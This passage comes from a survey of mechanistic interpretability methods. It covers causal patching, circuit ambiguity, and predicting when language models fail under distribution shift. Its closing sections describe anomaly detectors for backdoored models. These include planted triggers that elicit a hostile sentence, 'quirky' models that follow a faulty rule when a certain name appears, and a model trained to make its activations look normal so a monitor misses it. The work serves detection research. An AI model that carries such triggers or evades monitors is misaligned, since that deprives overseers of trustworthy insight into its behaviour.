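In the GPT-2 table, the learned residual-stream direction moves the output more than the whole residual stream does, although the direction is part of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can exceed the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the two hidden states and w the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden state. Patching along a direction d of length 1 adds (d·Δ)d to the state, so for small changes the effect on the output is:

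e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

Added up over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects equal w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. For one pair of inputs, the largest possible effect is:

½ (w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

In the three-neuron network, Δ is (4, 0, 4) and w is (0, 2, 1). Patching the whole state raises the output by 4, but patching only the best single direction raises it by about 8.3, and patching the remaining directions lowers it by about 4.3. If w and Δ are perpendicular, patching the whole state doesn't change the output, but patching the best direction does. That direction combines a disconnected part with a dormant one, as in the illusion.

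DAS usually trains its direction with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared such directions with whole-state patches at 18,221 locations in six small language models. At 16,489 of them, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state patch. At 4,300 locations, it moved the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of swapping the entire input. Holding later attention patterns fixed removed about three quarters of the total effect at these locations, so it came largely from changes in those patterns.

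When the researchers instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole-state patch, it produced an effect close to that one. Any method that hits its target would do the same, so the size of a learned effect partly reflects the target the researcher chose. They recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside every learned one, and not treating a learned effect as evidence that the network uses a location where the whole-state patch has no effect.

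Comparing a direction's patch with a whole-state patch measures only the size of their effects, so it doesn't show whether the direction carries the right information. Patching Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, yet they had good independent evidence for that direction. A whole-state patch also measures only a net effect. If a component contained two working mechanisms that cancelled each other on ordinary inputs, the patch would show no effect, but a shift in the inputs that disabled one mechanism would let the other affect the output.

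### Many circuits for the same behaviour

A related problem is that several different circuits in a network can each reproduce its answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 that gave perfect answers with the rest of the network deleted. On average, the neurons in each of these circuits could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways consistent with their activations.

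They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. Méloux and colleagues note that this ambiguity may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network on the inputs studied.

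It does matter for inputs outside that range. In the earlier invented network, whose backup computes max(0, x₂ − p), a circuit with only the primary part outputs x₁, and one with only the backup outputs x₂. Both match the network's output exactly on ordinary inputs, where x₁ and x₂ are equal. But if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Neither circuit describes the whole network, which outputs the larger input.

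Researchers can disagree about real networks in the same way. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism. A third study later found both partly correct.

However, different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models using ACDC, a method that removes connections that barely affect the output. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence, but the frequency of the words varied. Circuits for rare words were larger and contained different connections, which looks like specialisation.

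Functional tests did not support that reading. Connections found only for one frequency range also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on the same range also gave different circuits, which means that much of the variation came from the search.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. The method correctly found two mechanisms. It could still have missed very small differences in the Pythia models, or differences inside individual components.

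An auditor who extracts one circuit from ordinary inputs and a different one from shifted inputs therefore cannot conclude that a dormant mechanism has taken over. The auditor has to test each circuit on both kinds of input, keeping only the connections in that circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the common practice of keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

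### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Researchers usually choose between circuits by *faithfulness*, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's outputs when they replace all activity outside it. The replacement also changes the inputs to components inside the circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this side effect can make a worse circuit score higher.

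They compared pairs of equally large circuits. The faithfulness score measured how close each circuit's output probabilities were to the model's on one set of prompts. On separate prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the model's answer or, on one task about years, a correct answer. Among circuits found by four automatic search methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the separate prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

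Some reversals are expected, because close probabilities and matching answers are different standards and each set had only 100 prompts. But the type of replacement made a large difference. On the task about years, where the second year of a range must be later than the first, the researchers made small and large changes to a published circuit and compared the results. The score ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit ranked first answered correctly 25.5 percentage points less often on average than the other.

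Geng and colleagues then restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent reversals, and in 96 of them the score changed to favour the better circuit. This is good evidence that the altered surroundings contributed, but they had selected these cases, so the figure does not apply to all reversals. Their measure of the better circuit also replaces activity outside that circuit, so it cannot establish which circuit the intact model uses.

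### From an intervention to an input

In the three-neuron network, the second neuron receives nothing from the input, so no value of x can activate it. An auditor looking for dormant alternatives may still mistake the pathway through it for one, because that pathway drives the output only after an edit.

A small change would make the alarm real. Suppose the network has two inputs that are always equal on ordinary data, and its hidden state is:

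h = (x₁, x₂ − x₁, x₁)

On ordinary data, this hidden state is again (x, 0, x), and every patch in the first table gives the same result as before. But if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, the second neuron is 4 and the output is 9. A version whose second neuron was always 0 would output 1. As with the silent backup, we can tell these two networks apart only by examining the weights or testing on unequal inputs.

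Nobody has established which kind of pathway the learned directions in language models activate. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether unedited inputs can also activate the pathways they found through edits. To show that one of these pathways is a dormant alternative, an auditor would have to find an unedited input that activates it, then block the pathway on that input and check whether the answer changes.

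## Five language-model tasks: checking whether the known mechanism still runs

Finding a dormant pathway in advance is hard, but an auditor who already has the new inputs can more easily check whether the mechanism that usually produces right answers is still working on each of them. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used this check to predict which answers a language model would get wrong after a shift. Their results are the strongest evidence that knowing the active mechanism helps predict a model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. The method also needs only one model, unlike the forecasts from attention patterns in the bracket networks.

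Huang and colleagues start from a published account of how models solve the task. They first use DAS on ordinary inputs that the model answers correctly, to find where the model stores each intermediate variable in that account. They then check on every new input whether the stored value still carries the answer.

### The price-range task, step by step

For one prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct must answer whether an item's price, such as $6.10, falls between two bounds, such as $3.50 and $8.20. In the published account, the model checks whether the price is above the lower bound (P) and whether it is below the upper bound (Q), and answers yes if both are true. DAS found a single direction for each check at the whole-number part of the item's price, in layers 8 to 10 for P and layers 11 and 12 for Q.

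Suppose a new prompt has lira signs instead of dollar signs, and the model answers yes. According to the account, P and Q must both be true. *Counterfactual simulation* tests this as follows:

1. Take a dollar prompt that the model correctly answers with no because the price is too low, so P is false and Q is true.
2. Copy the value of P from the lira prompt into this run and leave everything else alone. If that value really means "true", the answer should change to yes.
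3. Take another dollar prompt, in which the price is too high, and do the same with Q. The answer should again change to yes.
4. Repeat with other dollar prompts and count how often the expected answer appears.

If the model answers no to the lira prompt, one of the checks must have failed. The experimenter then copies P and Q, one at a time, into dollar prompts with a correct yes, and one of the two should change the answer to no. With k patched runs, the score is:

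score = (1/k) × Σ [answer in patched run i = expected answer]

The bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. A high score predicts that the model will answer the new prompt correctly. Using many dollar prompts averages out the effects of anything else in them.

The expected answer here comes from the model's own answer to the lira prompt, so the score measures whether the internal checks support that answer. A model that misread 6.10 as 9.10 and then applied both checks faithfully would get a high score for a wrong answer.

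*Value probing* takes less computation and needs no patching. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the directions that DAS found, using only ordinary inputs with correct answers. The score for a new input is the highest probability the classifier gives to any value. A low score means that the model's internal state does not clearly match any of the usual values. But a state far from all the usual ones can still get a high score, because a linear classifier's highest probability tends to rise with distance from its boundary.

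### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues tested each task under two shifts that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the right way to solve the task:

- **Price range:** lira signs, or typing errors and stray punctuation.
- **Repeated names:** the task behind the GPT-2 name circuit, with the names of Chinese poets in Chinese characters, or reworded as a question about a story.
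- **Countries:** naming the country a city is in, with the prompt's labels in Japanese, or with example cities that are all in Suriname.
- **Multiple choice:** questions from the MMLU benchmark, with options labelled Alfa to Delta instead of A to D, or with a fifth option stating that the correct answer is A.
- **Harry Potter:** following an instruction to pretend not to know the books when asked where a passage comes from, with longer passages or a reworded prompt.

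The table gives the AUC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The confidence column shows the best of four scores based on the model's output probabilities. The next column shows the better of two ordinary probes, which learn from right and wrong answers without using the known mechanism.

| Task and shift | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
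| Price range, lira signs | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Price range, typing errors | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Names, in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Names, reworded | 0.650 | 0.749 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| Countries, Japanese labels | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Countries, Suriname examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, new labels | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
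| Multiple choice, extra option | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation had an average AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.723 for the best single earlier method. Huang and colleagues report this difference as a 13.84% gain, meaning percentage points. Compared with the best earlier method for each shift, chosen in hindsight, the average gain is about 6 points, and most of that comes from the lira signs and the Chinese names. In this comparison, counterfactual simulation gained only 3 or 4 points on four shifts and did worse on two.

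On dollar prompts, an ordinary probe of the prompt's last word scored 0.955, higher than counterfactual simulation at 0.907. After the shift to lira signs, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. The probe had evidently learned cues to a right answer that depended on the usual format.

Another comparison varied how hard the shift was. The model named 89% of countries correctly when the example cities were all in Vietnam and 72% when they were all in Suriname. Over the same range, the AUC of one confidence score fell from 0.903 to 0.693, while the AUC of counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

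The largest gains came on tasks that a few lines of code could solve, so nobody would need the method there. The gains also depend on how the experimenters set the expected answer. In the name task, Huang and colleagues allow the expected answer to come from the prompt instead of the model's answer. The prompt determines the right name, so a score calculated that way would use the information it is meant to predict. The 0.997 is less impressive if it was calculated that way.

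On multiple-choice questions, where the gains were small or absent, the account covered only how the model selects an option, not how it works out the law or algebra. The method works with partial knowledge of a task, but it cannot check steps that the account leaves out. It also needs labelled ordinary examples. DAS trained only on correct answers, but choosing the layers required a validation set that also included wrong answers.

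### Right answers by another route

Huang and colleagues label each answer only as right or wrong, and they do not separately examine right answers that the model reached through a different mechanism. If the usual mechanism failed on a new prompt but a backup supplied the right name, the check would fail and the method would wrongly predict an error. When the answer is wrong, a failed check does not identify what produced it instead.

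*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) shows that language models reach the same answer in several ways. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can answer "Who loves pie?" by using the position of the pair, by looking up the name attached to "pie", or by following a direct pointer to "Ann". All three usually give the same answer, so the researchers patched in activations from prompts designed to make them give different answers.

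This mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the prompt contained twenty groups of items, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's behaviour in the middle. The other two mechanisms partly compensated. An auditor who checked only the position variable could therefore mistake a correct answer in the middle of the list for a failure.

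The opposite error, predicting that a wrong answer is right, is more serious when cues are redundant. In all ten shifts the model's usual method remains valid, because comparing numbers works whatever the currency. But if a network that uses colour to identify squares is given a blue triangle and answers "square", its colour mechanism would pass every check, and the audit would predict that the answer is right. Confirming that the known mechanism is running supports an answer only if that mechanism is still the right one for the new input.

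A check can also come too early in the computation. Huang and colleagues found variables in early layers that strongly affected the answer when patched but predicted correctness poorly after a shift. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

### The same methods on code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applied both methods to models that judged whether their own programs were correct. The paper had no detailed account of how a model judges code, so it looked for a single variable, the yes-or-no verdict, and tried to predict when that verdict was right.

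For Qwen3-Coder-30B, predictors fitted on programs in one language and tested on another averaged an AUC of 0.728 with either method, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe and 0.643 for the model's confidence. Value probing led the best rival for each pair of languages by about 0.04. For gpt-oss-20b, neither method had a significant lead, and no method transferred reliably between two collections of programming problems.

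For Qwen3-Coder, the learned directions did much better than random sets of directions. In some layers of gpt-oss, patching the learned directions switched the verdict over 90% of the time, but reading them predicted errors no better than reading random ones. A direction that controls the verdict therefore does not necessarily indicate whether the verdict is right. Much of the signal came from identifying problems that the model judged poorly. When Campos and colleagues compared programs written for the same problem, the AUC for Qwen3-Coder was only about 0.62.

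### Flagging unusual processing without an account of the task

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* compares a model's internal processing on a new input with its processing on trusted inputs and flags large differences. It does not require an account of the task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that current methods for splitting activations into features identify which features are active, not which mechanisms are, because the mechanisms are in the weights.

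Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a name like Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when a name like Bob did. The anomaly detectors learned from easy Alice questions and had to distinguish harder Alice questions from Bob questions. Some detectors achieved a perfect AUC on arithmetic. The average AUC for Llama 3.1 8B was close to chance on city populations and sentiment, although the model had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. No detector worked on every task and model.

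This experiment includes the hard case, because the faulty rule gives the right answer on some questions. One detector, which measured how isolated an input's activations were from those of trusted inputs, did about as well on those questions as on the rest: 0.763 against 0.768 for Llama, and 0.841 against 0.807 for Mistral 7B. But the detectors may have been responding to the type of name rather than the rule. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the two original names with a varied set, detection got worse on most tasks.

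Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how the loss changes on trusted inputs and on the new one, using the model's own answer as the label. If two inputs z and z′ rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together:

Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′)

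Here ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and Σ describes how far the weights vary in each direction. Weights that only a dormant mechanism uses can change without affecting the trusted losses, so an input that activates the mechanism should correlate weakly with the trusted inputs.

The detector reached an AUC of at least 0.98 on behaviours planted in language models. In one test, where the trigger was a biography identifying the user as a software engineer, the best rival, which used activations, reached 0.761. The detector also worked on a model trained to make its activations look normal. However, every trigger in these tests produced the same hostile sentence, which did not occur in the normal responses, so the detector may have been responding partly to that sentence. Tests on images avoid this problem because the triggers produced ordinary class labels. On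 a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards blocking triggered images without rejecting normal ones, the detector scored 0.93 and the best rival scored 0.83.

The method is slow, taking 12 to 26 seconds per input on language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. It also requires trusted inputs on which the mechanism, not just the answer, is known to be normal. On unfamiliar images without planted triggers, Keenan and colleagues found it competitive with simpler methods but not consistently better. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* suggests testing detectors on distinct mechanisms that pretrained models already contain, which might be more realistic than planted ones.

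Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, studied errors that nobody had planted. They traced which internal features influenced each step of a model's written reasoning, then trained a classifier to recognise faulty steps from the structure of those influences. Its AUC was 0.92 for arithmetic, 0.76 for Boolean logic and 0.70 for school mathematics problems, higher than that of every rival method. The classifier needs labelled errors, and the patterns that marked errors differed between domains. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, and the classifier's average precision there was about 1%, so the great majority of the steps it flagged would have been correct.
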